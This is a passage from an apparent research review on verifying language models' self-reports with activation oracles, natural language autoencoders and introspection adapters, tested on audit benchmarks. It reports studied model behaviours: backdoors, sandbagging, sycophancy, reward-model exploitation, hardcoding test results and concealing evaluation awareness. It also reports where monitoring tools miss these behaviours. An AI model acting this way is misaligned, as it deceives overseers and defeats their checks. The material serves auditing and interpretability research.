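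*Inoculate or reflect*, an outside test, shows how the behaviour can diverge from the principle. It used a version of Qwen3-8B that had learned to praise users' answers to arithmetic problems and agreed with wrong answers 52% of the time. Reflection training cut this to 1.8%, but the model then disputed 54% of *correct* answers, compared with 13% for the untrained model. It had partly learned to contradict people, which does not follow from any reflection on checking the arithmetic. The test covers one model, one task and one training run.

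### Whether the signature would survive a new context

Atkinson and colleagues tested few kinds of shift. The characters in the 32 pairs were new to the frozen models, but the task kept its format of five named attributes and preferences that combine by addition. In another model family, Google's Gemma 4, only the 31-billion-parameter version gave accurate reports. These did not emerge late in training as they had in Qwen, though the faithful adapter the researchers examined had the same early-layer pattern. The attribution comparison covers only Qwen3-32B.

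In a single run, Qwen3-32B's reports stayed comparatively accurate throughout training, with no pronounced early collapse, when the model could write out its reasoning first. The model may work out its preferences by trying out choices in writing. Its reports would then be accurate through a different mechanism from the one attribution patching detected, and a signature learned without written reasoning might miss it.

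The effects of counterfactual reflection training did carry over between different kinds of context, since the role-plays look little like the interrupted tasks. But the main results come from one Claude model, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know how broadly the method generalises or whether it could implant anything more specific than considering ethical principles.

Applying attribution similarity to free-form reasoning would be harder still. The method compares parts of a small adapter that holds the preference, while most of a deployed model's behavior comes from weights across the whole network. The evaluator also has to mark the tokens that express the decision and the report. This is easy when the decision is "A" or "B" and the report is five numbers, but a model may develop a diagnosis over several paragraphs. Finally, the evaluator would need to recalibrate a threshold that separates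 good and bad reporters of linear preferences, using free-form cases where someone already knows which reports are true.

Activation patching needs neither an adapter nor linear preferences, so it looks like the better starting point for the medical model that leans towards its user's suggestions. An evaluator could pair two consultations that contain the same suggestion, one where deleting it changes the diagnosis and one where it doesn't. Copying activations between them would show whether the diagnosis and the model's report of the suggestion's influence change together. If they change together in short consultations but not in long ones, the reports are grounded only in the short ones, even if they happen to be accurate in both.

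## Reading the activations with a second model

Activation patching can show that an activation affects a diagnosis, but not what the activation contains. A probe gives a score for one concept and the Jacobian lens gives a list of words, so an evaluator still has to work out how either relates to a self-report. Researchers have therefore trained language models to turn activations into sentences, which an evaluator can compare directly with the self-report.

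*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a case where this helped. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the conflict. Sentences generated from its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own answer. Most of the evidence for this explanation came from a follow-up check, which used the kind of trace that revealed how Claude adds 36 and 59. The researchers found features for "ends with 91" active while the model was still reading the problem.

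### Asking an oracle about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that researchers have trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, explain the usual design. The oracle is a copy of the model under study, called the target, with its own LoRA adapter. The target processes a prompt, and the researcher records its activations $h_1, \dots, h_K$ at one layer for the last ten tokens. The oracle's prompt contains ten placeholder tokens and a question, such as "What is the secret word in this text?" At an early layer, the researcher adds each recorded activation to the oracle's own activation $r_k$ at the matching placeholder:

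$$\tilde r_k = r_k + s\,\lVert r_k\rVert\,\frac{h_k}{\lVert h_k\rVert}$$

The strength $s$ is normally 1. The operation is the same as steering, but here it gives the oracle information. With $s = 1$, if $r_k$ is (0, 10) and $h_k$ is (3, 4), the result is (6, 18). An $h_k$ of (30, 40) would give the same result, because the oracle receives only the direction of $h_k$.

The adapter learns from about a million examples that pair saved activations with a desired output. The outputs are answers about a system prompt, yes/no classifications, or the tokens that surrounded the activations. Researchers could collect these examples because the right output is known from the text. They have no comparable supply of correct answers about what a model was computing, so using an oracle to find that out relies on generalisation from these examples.

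A secret-word game shows that oracles can extract information that the text doesn't state. Researchers fine-tune a target model to give hints about one of 20 words without ever writing it, and the oracle sees only the target's activations. Without them, it could name the right word at most 5% of the time. Torrielli and colleagues tested four oracles, which named the word in 22 to 43% of cases when they answered freely.

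### Training an autoencoder on its own reconstructions

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no questions and no labelled answers. It consists of two language models, both built from copies of the target. The verbaliser turns an activation into a short text, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that text alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train them together:

1. Run ordinary text through the target and save an activation $h$, scaled to length one.
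2. Have the verbaliser write several different explanations of $h$.
3. Pass each explanation $z$ to the reconstructor, which outputs an estimate $\hat h(z)$.
4. Give each explanation the reward

$$r(h, z) = -\lVert h - \hat h(z)\rVert^2$$

5. Use reinforcement learning to make the verbaliser favour the explanations that scored best, and train the reconstructor to get closer to $h$ from the same explanations.

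When both vectors have length one, the reward depends only on the angle between them. A cosine of 0.9 gives a reward of -0.2, and a cosine of 0.7 gives -0.6. The researchers measure progress by the fraction of variance explained, where 0 means the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect recovery. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The words affect the reward only through what the reconstructor does with them, so they don't have to be true or even readable. A private code would score as well as English if both models learned it. A false detail can also earn reward. If the reconstructor has learned that the name of a Korean king points to the region of activation space for texts on Korean history, then naming him helps even if the text doesn't mention him.

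The verbaliser's explanations sound like accounts of a model's thoughts partly because it was first trained to imitate summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers added this step because untrained copies of the target produced nonsense. They had Opus 4.5 summarise text snippets, asking it to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. Later in training, a penalty kept the verbaliser from drifting too far from these summaries.

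*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states the objection more generally. Good reconstruction shows that a text identifies a particular state, much as a street address identifies a house. Testing whether the state plays the role the text describes requires an intervention.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took an explanation of Opus 4.6's activations at the end of the first line of a couplet about a carrot. The explanation mentioned "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. They rewrote it to mention a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model along the difference between the outputs. About half the time, the model then ended the second line with "mouse" or "house". In another case, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Steering with an explanation in which "reward" was changed to "penalty" made the model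 give odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did. The second result is stronger because the edit contained no words about odd numbers that could have leaked into the answer.

The researchers also tested whether the explanations hid information in a private code. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstructed activations only slightly less accurate, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the text, though that meaning can still be wrong.

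### Informative explanations full of false claims

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) separately measured the usefulness and accuracy of explanations from four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. One automated judge saw only the explanation and answered questions about features of the original text, such as its topic, tense or sentiment. It was right 79 to 86% of the time. A second judge checked each claim in the explanation against the text and found 76 to 93% of the claims unsupported or contradicted.

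These results are compatible because an explanation can get a detail wrong and still convey the right theme. One source text reads "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". The explanation gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three are false, but a reader could still tell that the text gives someone's real name.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, whose claims about themes were more often right than its claims about names or quotations. They found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though deleting a true claim from an explanation hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one. When Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders on three open models, the rate rose by up to 11 percentage points. The two teams used different models and judges,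 so the trend may depend on the set-up. Lek and colleagues also cite work by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner in which autoencoders with different starting points reconstructed activations about equally well, but their explanations differed in plausibility.

### Unsupported by the text, but possibly true of the model

A claim can lack support in the text and still describe the model correctly. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Explanations of its activations repeatedly described the user as a native Russian speaker, well before the model wrote any Russian. The prompt did not establish this, so a judge comparing the claim with the text would probably reject it. But the claim fits the model's later reply in Russian, and the researchers later found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English and left the reply in its original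 language.

A verbaliser can also make the reverse error, for example by correctly guessing that a legal text mentions a judge when nothing in this activation encodes one. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) therefore counts a claim as faithful only if it is true of the activation and grounded in it.

Lek and colleagues did not score claims about hidden computation or about text still to come, so the 76 to 93% does not apply directly to these claims, which are the ones an evaluator most wants to compare with a self-report. It is still a reason for caution, because the same verbaliser produces both the scored and unscored claims under the same reward.

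Researchers can test claims that nobody can look up by changing the model's state in a known direction and checking whether the explanations change to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Steering Opus 4.6 towards its representation of a test increased the share of transcripts with explanations that mentioned a test, on all six sets of prompts, and steering away decreased it. Rewriting prompts to look more like real use lowered the share or left it the same, though several differences were within noise. The explanations therefore track the suspicion, but the share doesn't measure how strongly the model suspects a test.

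Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to a claim if it recurs at neighbouring tokens, since recurring claims about the text were more often true. This is a sensible way to filter out invented names, but it would work less well against systematic errors, because a verbaliser may repeat the same wrong guess at the next token.

### Flow-NLA

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to what the reward can measure. Many activations could lead to the same explanation. If $\mu$ is their average, the lowest expected loss that any reconstructor can achieve is

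$$2 - 2\lVert\mu\rVert$$

Suppose four activations are equally likely: (1, 0), (-1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, -1). The explanation "horizontal" correctly rules out the last two. But the first two average to (0, 0), as do all four, so the loss is the same as with no explanation, and this true and useful information doesn't raise the reward.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, adds random noise to the activation and gives the reconstructor both the noisy version and the explanation, which it uses to remove the noise. If the noisy version of (1, 0) is around (0.55, 0.5), it could almost as easily have come from (0, 1). The word "horizontal" indicates that the original was (1, 0), so including it now increases the reward. The full reward sums the reconstructor's performance over a range of noise levels.

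| Target model | Training | Questions answered correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Released by Anthropic | 79.4% | 92.6% | 2.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Standard reward, rerun | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Released by Anthropic | 84.7% | 83.1% | 1.78 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Standard reward, rerun | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
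| Gemma 3 12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus 8B | Standard reward, rerun | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus 8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

The fairest comparison is between Flow-NLA and the reruns, which the team trained on the same kind of data. Flow-NLA lowers the share of unsupported claims by 9 to 17 percentage points with little loss of usefulness, but most claims are still unsupported. That share stays near or below its level at the start of reinforcement learning, so the method mainly stops training from adding to the unsupported claims that were already there. Lek and colleagues note that the new reward doesn't guarantee that the text supports a claim or that the claim describes the mechanism correctly.

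Bazzani and Mossing's *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes extensions that reduced false claims by other means and let autoencoders use activations from several layers and positions. Its tests are closer to an evaluator's needs, and one checks whether an explanation reveals that a hint misled the model. All scores improved early in training, but some got worse with longer training, so an autoencoder that reconstructs activations better may be a worse check on self-reports.

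### Guesses from the text and vague answers

An oracle might also answer correctly by reconstructing the nearby text from an activation and inferring the answer from that text, as anyone with the transcript could. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, call this text inversion. An oracle that works this way adds little to a check of a self-report. For example, if a user suggests sinusitis and the model diagnoses sinusitis, anyone reading the conversation might guess that the suggestion influenced the diagnosis.

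According to Lek and colleagues, Millicent Li and colleagues found that a reader may also draw on its own general knowledge. An oracle can also guess from the question it is asked. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one about a query on bypassing electronic locks, it invented an unrelated story about how memorable a brand name was. An NLA receives no question, so if it mentions Russian, the evaluator did not suggest it.

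Bauer and colleagues released AObench, a set of tests that includes a direct check for text inversion. The check gives the oracle activations from identical tokens that followed different contexts. If the answers do not change with the context, the oracle is probably responding to the tokens alone. The team also found that oracles trained on narrow tasks consistently matched linear probes but never clearly beat them, so a probe may be the better choice when an evaluator can fix the question in advance.

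Torrielli and colleagues cite a finding by Arya Jakkli and colleagues that about half the free-form answers from one family of oracles were too generic to be right or wrong. Bauer and colleagues blame vague answers on the training questions, many of which ask for things that an activation probably doesn't contain. They replaced these with questions about what a model would write next in its chain of thought, chosen so that the text so far doesn't give away the answer. Together with other changes, this raised the overall AObench score from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, which is still low.

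### How confident a reader should be

An oracle's answer doesn't indicate how reliable it is. Torrielli and colleagues compared ways to estimate reliability on 6,000 secret-word samples per oracle. The last three columns give each measure's AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones.

| Target model | Free answer right | Choice from 20 words right | Confidence the oracle states | Agreement among 20 samples | Probability of the chosen word |
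|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

An evaluator who uses the oracle to check a model's self-reports can't rely on the oracle's report of its own confidence. On Gemma 2, the oracle wrote "100" for essentially every sample, and on Qwen3.6 it was more confident on average when it was wrong.

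Limiting the oracle to a list of candidates helps most. In free text it often wrote a generic word such as "secret" or "password", and removing those options showed that it had more information than its answers revealed. An evaluator of the medical model could offer a similar list, such as symptoms, test results and the user's suggestion. The list would have to include the true cause. The evaluator would also need to give the same choices to a model that sees only the transcript, because in this case the transcript alone could reveal the answer.

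Without a list, repeated sampling is the best option. In a separate test by Bauer and colleagues, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only the cases where at least 8 of 10 samples agreed raised accuracy to 94.3% but left only 19.4% of the cases. Agreement measures consistency, so it would not expose an oracle that makes the same text-based guess every time.

Yes/no questions need similar care. On one test for sycophancy, an oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than chance, because it tended to answer "no" regardless of the case. But the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" still separated the cases with an AUROC of 0.83.

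### Whether readings help predict behaviour

A true account of why a model did something should help predict what it would do in different circumstances. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a test of this called CHIVE. An AI investigator looks for surprising behaviour in a model's replies, mostly to real user prompts, then edits the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 replies. When the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

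Each investigation produces claims that a given edit would change the behaviour. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was at most 15 points. A second AI system judges the claims using either the transcript alone or the transcript and a tool for reading the target's activations. The table shows the second system's AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

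| Predictor | Transcript only | With an oracle | With an NLA | With an SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and two of them made Gemini much worse. More tool calls, more token positions and better prompts did not change the result for Opus.

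The NLA's output usually mentioned both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, but it stated that the prompt caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the true claims. Weaker clues were more common. A judge who did not know which claims were true found supporting clues for 47% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. If half the claims are true, a claim with such a clue has about a 61% chance of being true. Much of the information in these clues was already in the transcript.

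The NLA's explanations can also mislead the predictor. In one case, Gemma had to fetch data for a channel on the streaming site Twitch, but the user hadn't named one. Gemma chose "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default value for a different tool. The NLA's explanations at that point were about famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor concluded that Gemma chose the name because of this fame and that changing the default would make no difference. But changing the default stopped Gemma from choosing "xqc". When the predictor had only the transcript, it had leaned towards the right answer.

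This seems to conflict with earlier successes, in which the same kinds of tools helped agents uncover hidden goals that researchers had trained into models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that narrow training leaves concepts in the activations that are unrelated to the conversation, so the second model only has to detect what is out of place. Ordinary behaviour usually depends on something already in the prompt. Concept injection differs from everyday self-reports in the same way.

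CHIVE is limited too, because it covers only behaviour whose cause someone can find by editing a prompt, which is where activation readers are least necessary. Karvonen and colleagues argue that failure on these cases is a bad sign for harder ones. Defenders of NLAs can reply that the main use of NLAs is to suggest hypotheses. But Karvonen and colleagues also gave older Claude models descriptions of four odd behaviours from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' work, and at least 60% of the time the models' first three guesses included the cause that the NLA had suggested.

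### Activations unlike the training data

There is some evidence that readers work beyond their training tasks. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports training an oracle that scored 84 to 92.5% on three kinds of yes/no question it had not seen in training, where guessing would score 50%. The paper also shows that a hit rate can be misleading. The readers had to identify a target word for each of several fine-tuned models, and "book" appeared in 40% of the readings for Qwen models with a different target word, so finding "book" for the right model was weak evidence that the reader had identified the target.

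*Fine-tuned targets* are a harder test. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its reply when it recognised a test, without mentioning this recognition in its reasoning. They then asked an oracle built on the original model whether the fine-tuned model believed it was in a test, using activations from before the symbol appeared. The best of 18 ways to score the oracle reached a median AUROC of 0.632 over four sets of prompts, and was at chance on one of them. With the oracle's adapter switched off, the same model reached 0.580, also using its best scoring method. The best Jacobian lens reading had a median of 0.717 and the best probe 0.661, so the difficulty is not specific to oracles. Part of it may come from the task, since the model might not yet have recognised the test when the researchers read its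 activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, but they did not study this carefully. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading every token of a transcript much longer than 10,000 tokens is impractical, and an evaluator has to choose which tokens to read. The choice of layer also matters. With Qwen3.6-27B, Torrielli and colleagues' oracle found the secret word in 41% of cases from activations three quarters of the way through the layers, but in only 6% from activations halfway through.

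A reader may also miss particular concepts. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines fine-tuned oracles that fail to report a concept that is present in the activation. Using two readers only partly solves this. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave an oracle and an NLA the same activations and found that their answers shared only a minority of concepts. If one reader doesn't mention a concept, that is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

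### When the reading and the report disagree

Suppose the medical model reports that it considered only the symptoms, while an NLA reading taken just before the diagnosis mentions deferring to the user's suggestion of sinusitis. An evaluator should first check whether the two conflict. A reading that mentions sinusitis but not deferring to the user is compatible with the report, because a model can represent a suggestion without being influenced by it.

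If they conflict, the evaluator should run a test that depends on neither. For a claim about what caused the diagnosis, the evaluator can use the deletion test to settle whether the report is right, sampling perhaps 30 replies for each version of the prompt. To find out whether the reader can be trusted on such questions, the evaluator needs readings from many consultations that contain a suggestion, including some where deleting it changes the diagnosis and some where it doesn't.

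| What went wrong | Effect of deleting the suggestion | Readings in other consultations |
|---|---|---|
| The report left out a real influence | The diagnosis changes | Mention influence mainly where deletion changes the diagnosis |
| The reader guessed influence from the text | The diagnosis stays the same | Mention influence about equally often in both groups |
| The report claimed an influence that was absent, and the reading did not | The diagnosis stays the same | Mention influence mainly where deletion changes the diagnosis |
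| The reader missed an influence that the report acknowledged | The diagnosis changes | Seldom mention influence in either group |

A second model that relies on the text instead of the activations will sometimes give the right answer, so one correct answer is not enough to show that it detected an influence. As with a probe, the comparison must also use consultations similar to the one in dispute.

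Some claims, such as a model's denial that it suspected a test, can't be checked with a clean edit to the prompt. The evaluator can instead rewrite the disputed sentence in the explanation, pass both versions through the reconstructor and steer the model along the difference, as with the rabbit and the mouse. As a control, the evaluator steers with equal strength using an unrelated edit. If only the relevant edit changes the behaviour, the explanation has some causal support. If neither does, the result is inconclusive, since the edit might have failed at that layer or token, and the evaluator should record the disagreement as unresolved.

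## Training models to report, then testing them on unfamiliar cases

Researchers train activation readers on questions whose answers they already know. They can train a model to report on itself in the same way, as long as they have another way to find the right answers. A model trained on thousands of right answers will probably do well on more questions of the same kind, but an evaluator needs to know how well it does on behaviours, topics and training methods that its training set didn't include.

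### Interpretability results as the answer key

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, took their answers from interpretability experiments. They kept one model, the target, fixed and fine-tuned a second copy or a different model, the explainer, to answer three kinds of question about it:

- What does this feature respond to? The researchers insert a sparse-autoencoder feature into the explainer's input as if it were a token, and the explainer describes the text that activates it.
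- What would patching do? The target completes "Paris is the capital of". The explainer predicts whether copying in an activation from "Rome is the capital of" would change the answer, and to what.
- What would deleting a hint do? The target answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a line such as "Hint: A". The explainer predicts whether the answer would change without the hint, and to what.

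The table shows how often explainers got the whole prediction right when Qwen3-8B was the target.

| Explainer | Patching | Deleting a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Most of the model's ability to report how hints affect its answers comes from training. Removing the hint changed the answer in about half the cases, but the untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6% of them. The trained Qwen scored 25 points higher than the trained Llama on hints, which Li and colleagues count as evidence of privileged access.

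The results for features suggest that similarity accounts for much of this advantage, as Song, Mahowald and Hu found for grammar. An automated judge gave the target model, Llama-3.1-8B, 76.2 points out of 100 for descriptions of its own features. Llama-3-8B, the previous version, scored 77.0 on the same features, while Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9 when it had to learn from scratch how the target's activations map onto its own, and 74.1 when the researchers trained that mapping first. On patching and hints, the researchers compared only Qwen and Llama, so a closely related model might have done as well as the target itself.

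Similarity mattered more when the researchers gave the explainers whole activations, after training them only on single features. Each description's score was the correlation between where it predicted the direction would be active and where the direction was active. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen scored about the same on single features (0.45 and 0.41), so testing on those alone would have missed the gap on whole activations, where Llama scored 0.50 and Qwen only 0.21. Copying the description of the most similar training feature scored 0.39 on whole activations, well above Qwen.

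An explainer can also succeed without access to the target. Li points out that anyone can guess that "Paris" and "capital" matter more than "the" in a sentence about capitals. The team guarded against this by balancing the patching examples so the answer changed half the time at every token position and in every block of layers.

An evaluator would want the medical model that leans towards its user's diagnosis to predict the effect of deleting a hint. But a line reading "Hint: A" is much easier to recognise than a doctor's passing mention of sinusitis, so the 83.4% may not hold for that model.

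### One adapter for many altered models

Interpretability experiments provide answers about single computations. To get answers about what training changed, researchers can make the change themselves. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, did this on a large scale, mostly with Llama 3.3 70B:

1. Choose a behaviour, such as playing down safety problems as a car mechanic. Prompt the original model $M$ to behave that way, and fine-tune a copy on the resulting replies. The copy is $M$ plus a small adapter $\Delta_i$.
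2. Repeat this to get nearly 700 copies in eight categories. These include harmless quirks, backdoors (behaviours that appear only after a trigger) and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance.
3. Freeze all the copies. Attach one further adapter $A$, the introspection adapter, to each copy in turn, and ask a general question such as whether it has any unusual characteristics. Train only $A$, so that each copy describes its own behaviour.

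If $x$ is the question, $y$ the right description and $\oplus$ the attachment of an adapter, the training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_{M \oplus \Delta_i \oplus A}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Two copies always share the same $A$, so if they receive the same question, any systematic difference between their reports must come from $\Delta_i$. This rules out guessing from the prompt, but it doesn't show that the report depends on the behaviour itself, because fine-tuning may leave other traces that correlate with the behaviour.

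The researchers tried to remove such traces from the training data. For copies that learned a rule of thumb, such as always choosing the cheapest home, they rewrote any reply that stated the rule. For backdoors, they added examples in which a wrong trigger led to an ordinary reply.

A second stage aims to reduce invented reports using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to favour the better one. Shenoy and colleagues kept 10% of the behaviours out of the first stage, collected the adapter's reports on them and had another model score each report's accuracy from 1 to 10. In each pair, the preferred report scored at least 7 and the other at least 2 points lower. Because the adapter had not been trained on the copies of the model with these behaviours, the pairs contain the kinds of mistake it makes on unfamiliar models. In further pairs, the preferred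 report was the true description and the other described an unrelated behaviour. DPO raised accuracy on held-out behaviours and raised it more on models that other researchers had built.

### Results on models built differently

Most of those models come from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B. It has four models for each of 14 behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Half of the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations and half from invented documents that describe it. All then received either milder or stricter training against confessing. An AI agent questions each model with the help of one auditing tool and succeeds if any of its ten guesses about the behaviour is right.

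Agents with the introspection adapter succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that works on the model's internals, a group that includes activation oracles. The lead may be smaller, because Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for a tool that has another model write many openings for the target to continue as plain text. That tool's score comes largely from the models trained on documents, where it succeeded more than 80% of the time, probably because it prompts them to produce more text like their training data.

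When Shenoy and colleagues asked the models directly, with the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 described their behaviour correctly at least once. One correct answer is a weak standard, because an evaluator who doesn't know the truth has to pick the right report from among the wrong ones. Agents find this choice hard even with good evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a model that cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. Its features clearly indicated competitive programming, but agents then asked generic questions about puzzles and code.

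The "known" answers are not entirely certain either. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check of 13 smaller AuditBench models, built from Qwen3-14B, against criteria fixed in advance. A model passed if it showed its supposed behaviour on more than half of the relevant prompts and clearly more often than the original Qwen did. Only 7 passed. If a model hardly ever shows the behaviour, a report that leaves it out may be accurate.

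Shenoy and colleagues also built nine models that answer encrypted harmful requests in the same cipher and otherwise behave normally. The introspection adapter was trained without examples of ciphers or of training against refusals. Another model condensed the adapter's reports into a list of five guesses. The list included the right behaviour in 57.8% of runs, and at least once for seven of the nine models. The adapter detected that the models no longer refused harmful requests but did not mention the cipher. In one successful list, the right answer, uncritical compliance, ranked second, behind a common false report that the model plays down medical emergencies.

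The hardest case was a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the flaws in reward models, the systems that score replies during training. It had picked up dozens of odd habits that supposedly earn high scores from reward models. With the adapter, it reported 16 of 52 habits, compared with 2 without it. It had generalised to one of those 16 without direct training. But it never stated the goal behind the habits, which was to score well with reward models.

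### Reports of behaviours that are not there

An introspection adapter tends to report a behaviour from its training set when it is applied to a model with no implanted behaviour, especially the original model $M$.

The resulting reports are hard to interpret, as tests on sandbagging models show. Shenoy and colleagues tested two models from a game run by the UK AI Security Institute, in which ten methods had failed to detect sandbagging reliably. With an adapter trained on other sandbagging models, the two models claimed some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of their replies. Similar AuditBench models that don't sandbag made the same claim in 15.8% of theirs. If one model in ten sandbags, a single claim raises the probability that a model is sandbagging from 10% to only about 19%.

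Asking many times would help only if the false-alarm rate were similar from model to model, and the researchers had no harmless version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama to check this. The details of the reports were also wrong. A typical report described the model as answering questions about current events incorrectly unless it received a password, which was the pattern in the adapter's own training set. The adapter may have detected sandbagging and described it in the only terms it had learned, or it may have responded to an unrelated similarity in how the models were trained. Shenoy and colleagues accept that they can't rule out the second explanation. Some reports described general underperformance, which the training set did not contain, and this favours real detection.

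Adapters are even worse at reporting behaviours that the original model already had. The researchers took two AuditBench models that never confessed, made a new set of altered copies from each, and trained an adapter on those copies. The adapter drew out the starting model's hidden behaviour in 8% of replies for one model and 10% for the other. When they added the same behaviours *after* training an adapter, the rates were 22% and 26%. This difference makes sense because a habit that every copy shares doesn't help explain how the copies differ. But it limits the adapters' use for evaluating deployed models, since much of what an evaluator wants to know concerns habits from a model's main training.

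In an outside test, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026, *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*) applied an introspection adapter to eight versions of Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without. The rate of correct reports ranged from 0.00 to 1.00, depending on the behaviour and how the model had learned it. Where the rate was close to zero, over 95% of the replies described some other behaviour, so a reader who saw only these replies would have no reason to suspect that the adapter had failed.

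Kutsyk and Zieliński propose training a new adapter for each model under audit, using that model's own fine-tuning data. They compute a direction for the learned behaviour by taking the difference between the model's average activations on the fine-tuning prompts and on ordinary ones. They then train the adapter to keep this direction active while the model answers general questions about itself. They use a second direction to keep the model describing the behaviour instead of performing it, since otherwise a model trained to switch into French may reply in French.

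This method produced some correct reports for all seven behaviours and roughly halved the rate of invented reports. Replacing the behaviour's direction with a random one produced no correct reports, so the content does come from the behaviour's direction. But the method needs the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have. It also puts the concept into the report much as concept injection does, so a correct report is better evidence about what the direction represents than about what the model could have reported unaided.

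### What the training set has to cover

The obvious remedy for poor generalisation is a more varied training set, and it works up to a point. Shenoy and colleagues trained adapters for Qwen3-14B on between one and seven categories of behaviour:

| Categories in training | Correct reports, new behaviours from the eight categories | Correct reports, AuditBench |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20.5% | 1.9% |
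| Five | Between these | 10.0% |
| Seven | 64.4% | No further gain |

With seven categories, an evaluator who tested only on behaviours like those in the training set would expect about six times the success rate the adapter achieved on AuditBench.

More varied training data can even make reports less accurate. For Llama 70B, including harmless role-play in the training set lowered the average rate of correct AuditBench reports from 40.5% to 25.6%. The researchers suspect that the harmless examples made the adapter less inclined to report harmful behaviour. If so, part of the higher rate came from a general tendency to report misbehaviour, which helps on a benchmark where every model has a hidden behaviour but would help much less on ordinary models.

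The quality of the reports depends on how researchers fine-tune the models as well as on the behaviour. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) found that reports get worse when the tested models differ from the training models in adapter size, learning rate or number of passes through the data. One reason is memorisation. With 520 training models, the adapter had nearly memorised the right reports after 300 steps, and further training did not improve its performance on AuditBench.

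They therefore made extra training models by averaging the weights of existing ones. For two models with weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, the merged model is

$$\tilde\theta = \lambda\,\theta_A + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_B$$

where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. Merged models tend to show both behaviours, so another model combines the two descriptions into one correct report. When three quarters of the training models were merged ones, correct reports on the Qwen version of AuditBench rose by 4.7 percentage points, from about 15% to about 20%. Multiplying each model's changes by a random factor stopped the late decline but did not raise the best score, so the benefit does not come from variation alone.

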